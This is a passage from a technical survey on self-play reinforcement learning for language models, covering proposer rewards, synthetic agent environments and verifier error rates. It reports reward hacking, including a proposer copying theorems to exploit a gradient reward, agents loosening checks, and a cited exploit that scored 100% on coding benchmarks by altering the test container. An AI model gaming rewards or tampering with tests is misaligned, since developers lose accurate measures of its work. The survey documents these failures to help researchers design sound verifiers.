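In a model with only two parameters, the reference gradient might be (3, 4), and two tasks might have the gradients (4, 3) and (10, 0). The second task has the larger inner product with the reference (30 against 24), but the first gets the higher reward because its cosine is larger (0.96 against 0.6). In single runs with a way of estimating the gradients that takes more computation, the cosine beat the inner product by 2.3 points on coding and 3.0 on mathematics.

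The main experiment added this reward to Absolute Zero's loop with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems with written solutions, which the proposer never saw. A task earned the cosine reward only if the solver solved it in some attempts and failed in others. The table shows the scores at the end of training for all three kinds of reward.

| Proposer's reward | Work added to each step | GPU-hours | Coding | Mathematics |
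|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (Absolute Zero) | None beyond the solver's attempts | 71 for 200 steps | 57.6% | 47.9% |
| Measured improvement (SOAR) | 16 training runs and 17 tests | 109 for 20 steps | 42.2% | 33.2% |
| Gradient agreement (CompassPlay) | Gradients for each eligible task | 95 for 200 steps | 59.2% | 50.6% |

The SOAR run ended with lower scores than the starting model's 46.6% on coding and 40.5% on mathematics. It was a single run of a reimplementation that differed from the original method in five ways, so it is better evidence about SOAR's compute use than about how well SOAR works. It used more than 11 times as much compute per step as CompassPlay.

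CompassPlay's advantage over the difficulty reward is small at equal compute. At 69 GPU-hours it led by 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics, but at 40 GPU-hours the difficulty reward led on both. The mathematics scores varied a good deal between the three runs. CompassPlay also had access to 32 solved mathematics problems that the difficulty reward did not, so some of its gain on mathematics may come from those problems.

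In a second experiment, on theorem proving, the proposer wrote a new theorem after being shown one that the solver had already proved. The proof of the original theorem supplied the reference gradient. This left a loophole, because a copy of a theorem has a similar gradient. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies of the theorem in the prompt, many with only the names changed.

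Multiplying the cosine by one minus the share of overlapping words reduced copying to below 0.5%. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.9 and an overlap of 0.95 then gets a reward of 0.045, while a new theorem with a cosine of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.4 gets 0.3. With this reward, the solver proved as many theorems in 93 rounds as it did in 150 with the difficulty reward, using 2,787 GPU-hours instead of 4,652. After 150 rounds it had proved 2,031 of 3,323 theorems, only slightly more than the 2,010 proved with the difficulty reward, and each method was run only once.

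### GASP: real problems as distant targets

A closed loop can drift toward problems that are hard but irrelevant. Outside material can guide it, and a small amount may be enough. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the proposer a few human-written examples. Jana and colleagues use real problems that the model can't solve. Out of 601 programming-contest problems, they found 146 for which all 100 attempts failed, both at every saved checkpoint of three ordinary training runs and with the published Absolute Zero model.

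The proposer writes an easier variant of one of these *goalposts*. It then writes a harder version of that variant without access to the goalpost, which discourages copying. In one goalpost, the task is to find how far a traveller in iron armour can move on a grid where magnets stop him. The task in the easier variant is to find the largest open area in a maze, and the harder version adds diagonal connections.

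The two stages have different rewards. For a pass rate of $p$, they are

$$r_{\text{easier}} = [4p(1-p)]^5, \qquad r_{\text{harder}} = 10p\left(\frac{1-p}{0.9}\right)^9$$

The first applies between pass rates of 0.3 and 0.7 and equals 1 at 0.5. The second applies between 0.1 and 0.5, equals 1 at 0.1 and falls to 0.48 at 0.25. A task with a pass rate outside the range gets −0.5. A separate filter rejects tasks that closely resemble earlier ones, and without it the results varied much more between runs.

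| Training of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | One attempt | At least one of 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 29.7% |
| Absolute Zero | 17.5% | 31.2% |
| Real problems | 18.9% | 33.1% |
| GASP | 18.3% | 33.7% |
| GASP and real problems | 19.9% | 34.5% |

These are scores on 216 later problems from LiveCodeBench. GASP roughly matched training on real problems, and combining the two did best. But the differences are small, and Jana and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on these same problems.

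Across three runs, GASP solved 11 of the 146 goalposts at some point, where solving one means that at least one of 100 attempts passed. Absolute Zero solved none, because the selection had removed every problem it could solve. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the goalposts alone also failed, as expected when no group of attempts provides a learning signal. GASP's successes did not always persist from one checkpoint to the next, so these problems were barely within the model's reach.

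### SWE-growth: a teacher for tasks that give no signal

Silent groups are an even bigger problem in software repair tasks. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had one model plant bugs in real codebases and a student, initialised from the same model, try to repair them. Tests confirmed that each bug broke the intended part of the program and nothing else. The student made four attempts at each of 63 such tasks. It failed every attempt on 47, succeeded on every attempt on 3 and had mixed results on 13, so 50 of the 63 valid tasks (79.4%) gave it no signal.

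A separate teacher model, which received no training, solved 17 of the 47 failed tasks at least once. SWE-growth uses the teacher in two stages. If the student fails all four attempts at a task and the teacher succeeds in at least two, the student learns to imitate the teacher's successful repairs. The student then tries again, and if it now succeeds in some attempts but not others, and the teacher still does better, GRPO trains the student on that task. The bug-writing model earns a reward when its task qualifies for either stage. In a small check, 12 steps of imitation gave the student mixed results on three of five tasks it had always failed.

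The student, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, started at 27.7% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of repair tasks from real projects. The final scores include TerminalBench, which tests how well a model uses a command line.

| Training | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Self-play without a teacher | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| Self-play with the teacher's repairs added | 29.9% | 14.7% |
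| SWE-growth | 31.7% | 17.2% |

The third row had a similar budget, so access to a teacher doesn't account for the whole gain. But on SWE-bench Pro, the last step amounts to only about 13 of 731 tasks. The reported error margins come from testing the trained models repeatedly, rather than from repeating the training. A replication would be especially useful because one round of training used only 20 of the teacher's demonstrations, 16 replayed examples and nine mixed groups.

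A teacher can improve a student even if it solves fewer tasks overall, as long as it solves some that the student fails. On 688 tasks, a teacher solved 192 and the untrained student solved 195, but the student solved 208 after one round of training with that teacher.

### Does the proposer need training?

The solver can also learn from tasks written by a proposer that receives no reward. Three groups tested how much this gives up.

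| Experiment | Before training | Only the solver rewarded | Both rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, coding and mathematics | 39.8% | 45.4% | 46.8% |
| CompassPlay's rerun of Absolute Zero, coding | 46.6% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| The same rerun, mathematics | 40.5% | 48.0% | 47.7% |
| OpenSIR, mathematics | 25.6% | 25.9% | 29.6% |

In Absolute Zero, rewarding only the solver produced about 80% of the gain. Leaving the proposer unrewarded lowered the score by 1.4 points, while not showing it its own earlier tasks lowered the score by 3.0. The rerun found a similar share for coding and no benefit from rewarding the proposer for mathematics, although CompassPlay's gradient reward beat the solver-only run on both. In OpenSIR, almost all of the gain disappeared without a trained proposer.

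Two differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. In Absolute Zero, the proposer and solver share weights, so an unrewarded proposer still changes as the solver learns. Kwan and colleagues froze their proposer in its initial state, and the difficulty of its problems then varied much more during training. The experiments also filter problems differently. Absolute Zero runs its tasks in Python, which removes many broken ones whether or not the proposer improves. OpenSIR relies on a vote, which lets many of them through, so it depends more on the proposer improving. Human judges found more than half of OpenSIR's first problems invalid, but only 3 of 50 after 200 steps of joint training.

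There is less evidence from agents. Liu and colleagues found that Explorer-Zero scored 85.1% on ALFWorld, compared with 66.4% for an earlier method with a frozen proposer, but the two methods also reward the solver differently. Liang and colleagues compared a frozen and a trained bug-writer on about two dozen tasks each. Training raised the share of bugs that the student always repaired from 8.7% to 24.0%, while the number it repaired only some of the time fell from 10 to 9. Training also made the teacher more reliable on tasks with such mixed results, which suits SWE-growth's selection rule but wouldn't help a student working alone.

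Rewarding the proposer adds little compute if the pipeline measures pass rates anyway. In the CompassPlay experiments, 200 steps took 71 GPU-hours with a rewarded proposer and 70 without. However, a developer who leaves the proposer unrewarded could skip measuring pass rates, which took up 44% of each step. If the pipeline has a reliable executor, it is reasonable to start without a reward, show the proposer its earlier tasks, and add a reward only if the tasks become too easy or too similar. If the labels come from a vote, the OpenSIR result is a strong reason to train the proposer from the beginning.

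## Building environments for software and tool-using agents

The bug-writer in SWE-growth worked inside codebases that already ran and had tests. Most of the work people want agents to do, such as booking travel or placing orders, comes with neither a running environment nor tests. An agent also changes its environment as it works, so the developer has to build that environment as well as the task.

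### What an agent task contains

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment by five main parts: its possible states, the agent's possible actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, what the agent observes, and the reward. In an online shop, the state includes a database of products, carts and orders, and the actions are clicks and typed text. The agent sees only the page on the screen, which can show "Added to cart" while the cart in the database is empty.

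Besides the prompt, a task in this shop needs:

- tools or buttons that are sufficient for the job;
- a starting state that the developer can restore before every rollout;
- a check on the result;
- proof that some sequence of actions passes the check.

Restoring the environment's state before each rollout matters because GRPO compares rollouts on the same task. If the first of eight rollouts buys the last mouse in stock and the state isn't restored, the other seven face a different task.

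The check can use the starting state, the final state and the *trajectory*, which is the record of the agent's messages and actions. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes verifiers for agent tasks, gives priority to the state wherever it is enough to decide the result, because an agent can say it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. The trajectory is still necessary for requirements that the database doesn't record, such as asking a customer to confirm before issuing a refund.

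*UI-Mate* requires a verifier to accept a finished example and reject the untouched starting state. The second condition is hard to meet when the right response is to change nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In one task, a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is identical to the starting one. To avoid rewarding an agent for giving up during training, the verifier for that task would have to confirm from the trajectory that the agent looked up the ticket and refused the refund.

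### One shop order, from draft to working task

In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate 500 small websites, including shops, banks and government services. One task was to order a wireless mouse for under $30. The pages looked plausible, but four faults made the task impossible.

| Fault in the draft | Repair |
|---|---|
| The route to the cart page was missing | Add it and link it to the product and checkout pages |
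| The mouse cost $24.99 in the product list and $34.99 on its own page | Show the database price, $24.99, on every page |
| "Add to cart" changed the page but not the stored cart | Make the button update the stored cart |
| The check required an order marked "placed", but no button could set that status | Add a "place order" action that sets it |

After these repairs, an agent can go from the home page through the search results, product page, cart and checkout to a confirmation. A program proves that a task can be done by trying sequences of actions, up to a fixed length, until one satisfies the check.

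The check itself also needs testing. Suppose, as an illustration, that the customer's account already contains an old order. Three possible checks would treat the final states as follows:

| Final state | Any order marked "placed" | A new order marked "placed" | A new order for a wireless mouse under $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing done | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Mouse in the cart, no new order | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
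| New order for a keyboard | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| New order for the $24.99 mouse | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The first check accepts the untouched state. The second rejects it and accepts the reference solution, but would also reward an agent for buying a keyboard. A developer therefore also needs to test checks on near misses. *Veritas* produces one kind by taking an agent's run and removing the last action that changed the database.

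Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also gave partial credit. At each step $k$, the reward is

$$r_k = \mathbf{1}[\text{task complete}] + 0.5\,(\Psi_{k+1} - \Psi_k) - 0.2\,\epsilon_k - 0.01$$

Here $\Psi$ is the weighted share of the task's conditions that the state meets, and $\epsilon_k$ is 1 if the simulator rejects an invalid change to the database. The mouse order has five conditions: the agent has visited the right product, the price is within the limit, the product is in the stored cart, the checkout form is valid, and the order is placed. If the conditions have equal weights and none is met at the start, meeting each one earns 0.1. An order completed in ten actions then earns 1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.4, while a run that stops after six actions with the mouse in the cart earns 0.3 − 0.06 = 0.24. Removing the mouse from the cart lowers $\Psi$, so an agent can't collect credit by repeatedly adding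 and removing it.

### What repairing the websites did for learning

The search found a working sequence of actions for only 48.6% of the tasks on the original websites. Simple rules, such as a test for dead links, raised the share to 53.2%, and repairs based on a single GPT-4 reviewer raised it to 70.4%. The full procedure used several GPT-4 reviewers, each checking for a different type of fault, and started repairs with the faults that others depended on. It reached 94.8% and took about 18 minutes per website.

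Because the same kind of search had guided the repairs, Zhang and colleagues repeated the measurement with a separately written search program. It gave 92.9%, and replaying a sample of tasks by hand gave 91.7%, so the improvement is not an artefact of the original search.

They then trained a very small policy (fewer than 10 million parameters, and not a language model) to choose among the actions available on a page. It completed 58.7% of tasks on unseen generated websites with the full procedure, and 38.5% without the reviewer that tests whether tasks can be done. The most common faults, such as placeholder text and malformed dates, did less damage than rarer ones such as a missing submit button.

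The policy also did better on three outside benchmarks. WebArena uses realistic websites, WebShop simulates an online shop, and MiniWoB++ consists of short browser exercises.

| Training | WebArena | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original websites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired websites, reward only at the end | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired websites, with partial credit | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

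The WebArena test had 180 tasks, so the first improvement there is about four tasks and could be chance. The gains on the other two are clearer. However, no run discarded the impossible tasks and trained on the rest, which would have taken less work than repairing them.

Impossible tasks would probably affect a language model trained with GRPO differently. If the reward is 0 or 1, they produce only silent groups, which waste compute but don't mislead the model. With partial credit, however, the model can learn to get further into a task it cannot finish, so developers who want to use partial credit should remove or repair impossible tasks first.

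### DeepSeek-V3.2: solutions and checks written together

In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its report on a successor to R1, DeepSeek describes an agent that builds complete environments:

1. The agent receives a category, such as travel planning, and collects or generates data for a database.
2. It writes tools for that database, such as a function that lists the hotels in a city.
3. It writes a simple task, a solution and a verification function, and revises the two functions until the solution passes.
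4. It makes the task harder in stages, updating the functions and adding tools where necessary.

The solution can call the tools and do calculations, but it cannot read the database directly. A passing solution therefore proves that the tools are sufficient, but not that the check matches the request, because the agent can also make a solution pass by loosening the check.

One task asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs at least 800 yuan, that day's two restaurants must together cost no more than 350 yuan and each be rated at least 4.0, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. The limits are looser for cheaper hotels. As with the route puzzles, checking a plan is much easier than finding a valid one.

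DeepSeek kept the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. This filter is loose, because a task with a true pass rate of 1% has a 63% chance of being kept, yet 92% of its groups of eight rollouts would contain no successes and so provide no learning signal.

On a random sample of 50 tasks, strong models of the time had plenty of room to improve.

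| Model | One attempt | At least one of four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 51% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 82% |

Low scores can come from broken tasks as well as hard ones, but GPT-5's result in the last column shows that at least four-fifths of the sampled tasks had an answer that the verifier would accept.

The synthetic environments supplied only about 5% of DeepSeek's 85,000 agent tasks. The rest used real tools for web search, software repair and running code. To isolate the effect of the synthetic tasks, DeepSeek took a version of V3.2 with no prior reinforcement learning and trained it only on those tasks. Its scores rose substantially on τ²-bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, three tests of tool use whose environments were not used in training. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning covered only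 code and search, showed no improvement on the same tests.

This is good evidence that practice with varied tools teaches something that code and search tasks do not. It is weaker evidence for synthetic tasks in general, because all three tests resemble the synthetic tasks more than they resemble software repair. DeepSeek did not report the reverse comparison, on code and search benchmarks.

Other developers have changed parts of this method. *ToolSpace* (2026) takes its tools, and the connections between them, from records of real tool use and generates data only when a task requires it. *Agent World Model* (2026) also generates databases, tools and checks, but a language model makes the final judgement after reading the check's output and the trajectory, because a synthetic environment may time out or fail to save a change, and a rigid check would penalise the agent for that failure. However,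 the model's own mistakes then enter the reward.

### CodeMidas: removing a feature from working code

Software offers a shortcut, because a working program already contains a solution. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMidas*, turn existing features into tasks, using only the source code:

1. An agent picks a feature with observable results, removes its core code and adjusts the rest of the project to form a coherent starting point.
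2. It describes the required behaviour and leaves the internal design open.
3. It runs the original code on chosen inputs and turns the results into tests. A review then removes demands that the description does not support, such as the exact wording of an error message.
4. It installs what the project needs and deletes anything that would reveal the solution, including compiled copies and old tests.
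5. The tests run in six fresh containers, which are isolated copies of the environment. Both runs on the starting code must fail, and all four on the original solution must pass.
6. Agents then attempt the task. One searches for leaked solutions, and a reviewer compares four other attempts with the test results. In a final set of attempts, a strong model must sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

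The repeated runs catch only some unstable tests. A test that wrongly fails 10% of the time still has a 66% chance of passing all four runs on the original solution. If the original code has a bug, running it can also make that bug part of the expected behaviour. The reviewer in the last step may notice when a correct attempt fails because of such a bug.

The process produced 5,545 tasks from 3,185 codebases in 23 programming languages. The median original solution is 142 lines long. Ye and colleagues trained MiMo-V2.5, a model from Xiaomi, on these tasks with GRPO and 32 rollouts per task. It improved on all five outside benchmarks, including these three:

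| Benchmark | Type of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Repairing software | 10.0% | 21.7% |
| ProgramBench | Building whole programs | 4.5% | 21.5% |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | Working at a command line | 63.7% | 72.2% |

The ProgramBench figure is the share of programs that pass at least 95% of their tests, so many of those programs may still contain faults.

Training on a random 3,000 of the finished tasks gave better results than training on 8,000 unfiltered ones on all three benchmarks. On DeepSWE, even 1,000 finished tasks did slightly better than the 8,000 (17.6% against 17.1%). The unfiltered tasks had skipped the cleaning, the container runs and all the filters in the last step, so the comparison can't show whether correct tests or suitable difficulty mattered more.

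The evidence that more tasks help is weaker. The model trained on the full set reached 21.7% on DeepSWE, and the one trained on 3,000 tasks reached 19.1%. But the training curves end at step 70, so if each step used 32 tasks, each run used at most 2,240. Neither run would have used all its tasks, so the difference may be due to chance or to which tasks were sampled.

Ye and colleagues keep the tests out of the environment until grading, so the agent can't read them. Hiding the tests does not alone stop an agent from tampering with the environment where they run. *Veritas* cites an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any task, because the official tests ran in a container that the agent or its code could alter.

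Running real code can also be slow. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked on tasks in which the agent has to train models, and each execution of its code took nearly 200 seconds on average. They generated new tasks with only 50 to 200 data samples each, which cut the time to under 15 seconds. For eight rollouts with ten executions each, total execution time falls from more than four hours to 20 minutes.

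### Worlds imitated by a language model

A language model can also act as the environment by predicting the response to every action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) contrasts these imitated worlds with executable ones, where code, which a model may have written, determines what happens, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. Imitation needs no working copy of the website or program, which makes it attractive where a real one is hard to copy or reset.

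However, predicting a tool's response is a different skill from keeping track of the data behind it. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the current data, an action and the code that carries it out. They asked the models to predict the data after the action, then compared the predictions with the result of running the code. When the action changed nothing, the models were right at least 97% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right only 22% of the time when the action changed one or two items, and 4% of the time when it changed seven or more.

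In the cases with one or two changes, the same model replied correctly to the agent 80% of the time. An imitated shop could therefore confirm an order that is missing from its records. The test somewhat exaggerates the problem because it requires an exact match, and some values, such as the time of an order, may be impossible to predict from the information given. The models also answered without extended reasoning.

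**DreamGym.** Despite these errors, agents can learn useful skills in an imitated world. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate three environments. The model learned from recorded steps in the real environments, each with a written explanation of why the action led to the next state. During the agent's training, the Llama model receives the task, the history and some similar past steps. It reasons about the agent's latest action, then writes a simplified version of the next page and decides whether the agent has succeeded. It also writes variations of tasks on which the agent has had mixed results.

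The table gives averages over three agents of 3 to 8 billion parameters, all trained with GRPO. ALFWorld is the household simulation from the Explorer-Zero experiments.

| Training | New real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| Imitated environment | 0 | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| Imitated, then real | 5,000 | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

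An attempt usually takes about ten steps, so 5,000 steps are roughly 500 complete attempts. The agents trained without any new real interaction nearly matched those trained the ordinary way on WebShop and scored 5.5 points lower on ALFWorld. They did better than ordinary training on WebArena, where the baseline success rate was very low. The paper's text describes success rates above 30% on WebArena, but its results range from 9.1% to 14.5%.

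Adding 5,000 real steps gave the best results on WebShop and ALFWorld, with a sixteenth of the 80,000 steps used when training only on real interaction. The advantage depends partly on the training method. With PPO, an older alternative to GRPO, the mixed approach beat training on 80,000 real steps by 3.8 points on WebShop but only 0.4 on ALFWorld. The zero in the table excludes the recorded steps used to train the imitator. For WebArena, those steps came from public attempts at the benchmark, so its test tasks may have influenced the imitated world.

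Skills carried over between similar environments. Agents trained in the imitated WebShop did better on WebArena than agents trained to copy recorded WebArena attempts, and the same was true in the other direction. Performance dropped sharply when Chen and colleagues moved agents from the web environments to ALFWorld.

**Combining code and imitation.** Most actions on a website, such as scrolling or opening a page, change no stored data, which may explain why imitation works better in training than the *EnvSimBench* results suggest. The simulator for the repaired websites takes advantage of this. It runs ordinary actions as code and asks a language model only for changes to stored data, which it validates before saving. Zhang and colleagues compared it with three alternatives:

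| Simulator | Match with the reference state | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Language model at every step | 97.1% | 22,400 |
| Language model for data changes, with validation | 96.3% | 3,900 |
| Language model for data changes, no validation | 88.2% | 3,600 |
| Code only, no changes to stored data | 71.5% | Not reported |

With validation, the combined simulator was almost as accurate as calling the model at every step and ran about 8.7 times as many episodes per hour. When the reward depends on exact records, as in the mouse order, a developer should keep them in a real database and check them with code. Full imitation is more useful for preparing an agent for an environment that is slow or difficult to reset, before some practice in the real one.

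## Checking that the reward is correct

A verifier that runs as code can still be wrong, and training then rewards whatever it accepts. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its *false-negative rate* is the share of right answers it rejects.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of such errors and identified four sources. The reference answer may be wrong. The program that extracts the model's answer may pick out the wrong text or use unsuitable settings. The check itself, whether a set of tests or a model acting as judge, may be too lenient or too strict. An agent may also be able to alter the check or the environment it runs in.

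### Which way each verifier errs

Wrong reference answers are common even in datasets that people wrote with care. Zhu and Kang (2026) had to correct 372 (62%) of 600 randomly sampled tasks from BIRD, a widely used set of questions to translate into database queries (*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*). Gupta and Joshi cite an error rate of 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of Python problems. A wrong reference causes correct answers to be marked wrong and wrong answers that match it to be marked correct.

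When the reference is right, the direction of the errors depends largely on the method of checking. Gupta and Joshi collected these rates from several studies:

| Verifier | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer matcher, competition mathematics | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model as judge, same problems | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| Weak model judge, medical checklists | 6.8% | 10.3% |
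| Weak model judge, science checklists | 4.4% | 19.8% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics | 39.2% | 2.0% |

An answer matcher accepts a response only if it can show that the answer agrees with the reference answer. A wrong answer rarely matches by chance, but a right one can be written in many forms, such as 1/2, 0.5 or "one half", and the matcher rejects any form it doesn't recognise. On general science questions, where answers vary more in form, matchers rejected 42% to 65% of right answers. A matcher's settings matter as much as the choice of matcher. One audit rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms, and four configurations of common matchers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of them.

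Tests usually err by passing wrong programs, because they try only some of the possible inputs and can miss the ones that expose a fault. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and MBPP+ later added about a hundred more. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that about 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the added ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a search that found wrong repairs that would pass the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

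A model judge can mistake a fluent wrong solution for a right one. Some judges even accept responses with no real content. Under deliberate attack, the average acceptance rate for such responses ranged from 6% to 81%, depending on the judge.

The last verifier in the table is an exception, since it is a model but errs mostly by rejecting correct repairs. When language models wrote tests for software repairs, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference repair. A developer therefore can't infer the direction of the errors from the type of verifier alone, and has to measure the rates of both false acceptances and false rejections.

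### What random errors do to the reward

Suppose that the verifier's errors are random, so that every wrong answer has the same chance $a$ of being accepted and every right answer the same chance $b$ of being rejected. If the true pass rate is $p$, right answers contribute $p(1-b)$ to the average reward and wrong ones contribute $(1-p)a$. The expected reward is therefore

$$E[r] = p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + Jp, \qquad J = 1 - a - b$$

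GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the constant $a$ cancels. The learning signal then depends on the difference between the expected reward for a right answer, $1-b$, and for a wrong one, $a$. This difference, $J = 1-a-b$, is known in statistics as Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier. When $J$ is 0, the rewards carry no information about correctness, and when it is negative, wrong answers earn more on average than right ones.

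GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the expected advantage of a right answer then exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q = a + Jp$ is the average reward. In a simplified model of training with learning rate $\eta$, the true pass rate changes over time according to

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\;p^2(1-p)^2$$

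Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether the model gets better or worse. If $J$ is positive and training is unlimited, random errors slow learning but don't change the model's final performance. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python tasks with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and accuracy fell when $J$ was negative. But with a fixed amount of training, errors lowered the final score even when $J$ was positive. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model scored 20.8 with correct rewards. At a $J$ of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

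For example, a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones has a $J$ of 0.7. In 1,000 rollouts at a true pass rate of 0.5, it rewards 400 of the 500 right answers and 50 of the 500 wrong ones, so about 11% of the rewarded answers are wrong. At a true pass rate of 0.05, it rewards 40 of the 50 right answers and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so about 70% of the rewarded answers are wrong.

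| True pass rate | Measured pass rate | Right answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | Share of rewards that go to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 400 | 50 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 160 | 80 | 33% |
| 0.05 | 0.135 | 40 | 95 | 70% |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

$J$ is the same in every row, and a right answer is always eight times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one. The average update therefore still favours right answers, but the signal is weaker on hard tasks. At a pass rate of 0.5, Rad and colleagues' formula gives an advantage gap 70% as large as it would be without reward errors. At a pass rate of 0.05, the gap is 45% as large.

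The case in the last row is a particular problem for generated tasks, because some of them are impossible. With a perfect verifier, attempts at impossible tasks would receive no reward. With this one, 57% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one reward, always for a wrong answer. A filter that keeps tasks rewarded at least once in eight attempts would therefore keep 57% of the impossible tasks and label them hard.

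On hard tasks, reducing false positives helps far more than reducing false negatives. At a true pass rate of 0.05, removing every false negative lowers the share of rewards that go to wrong answers only from 70% to 66%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 1% lowers it to 19%. A developer who makes the generated tasks harder should therefore also make the verifier stricter, even if it rejects a few more correct answers.

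### How much noise can training tolerate?

Two papers from 2026 appear to disagree about how much such errors matter. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems. Each time a problem came up, they flipped the test results for all 16 of its rollouts together, with a set probability. They then scored the model on 90 other problems with no results flipped. Each score below averages two evaluations late in training, over three to six runs at each setting. The model scored 0.487 before training.

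| Chance of a flip | Score | Difference from no flips, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 (runs varied widely) |

The formula for $J$ explains much of this. Flipping all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If each group is flipped with probability $f$, the expected advantage is $(1-f)A - fA = (1-2f)A$, which has the same sign as $A$ whenever $f$ is below 50%. However, a penalty for responses without any code was never flipped, so some of the improvement may come from learning to present an answer.

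Errors that affected rollouts separately did more damage than errors that affected a whole group, because they also distort the comparisons within a group. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 0.891 when whole groups were flipped together, 0.864 when each rollout was flipped separately, and 0.854 when each test result was flipped separately. The last two figures each come from two runs.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and later fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of right answers, so false negatives are unlikely to explain the difference, but each judge had only one run. Plesner and colleagues' conclusions are more cautious than their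 paper's title. They do not propose a general threshold below which noise is safe, and they state that their flips do not represent persistent errors.

To study persistent errors, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems whose reference answers were wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Other researchers had used this dataset as an example of completely wrong labels and reported surprisingly good results. Zhu and Kang checked the labels with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and manual inspection, and found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. They removed those problems, which left 12,769.

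A model trained with every remaining label wrong scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, than a model trained on correct labels. It scored 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC, an easier contest. The average drop grew from 1.5 points with 10% of labels wrong to 9.8 with all of them wrong. With half the labels wrong, five modified training algorithms, including one that received the true error rates, still scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO on correct labels.

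Human labeling errors also made training less effective. Zhu and Kang trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and corrected versions of the 600 database tasks. Training on the original labels gave results 5.7 to 12.1 points lower.

The two sets of results are closer than the titles suggest. A loss of 1.5 points at 10% is well within Plesner and colleagues' interval for the same rate, though the tasks and models differ. At 50%, the random flips were far worse than the wrong labels, because flipping half of all groups makes $J$ zero on every task, whereas wrong labels on half of the tasks leave the other half with correct rewards.

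For synthetic data, Zhu and Kang's experiment is usually the better guide. If a generator writes a wrong answer key, the key stays wrong each time the task comes up, and it often contains the same mistake a similar model would make. The resulting errors don't cancel over many attempts, as random flips partly do.

### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

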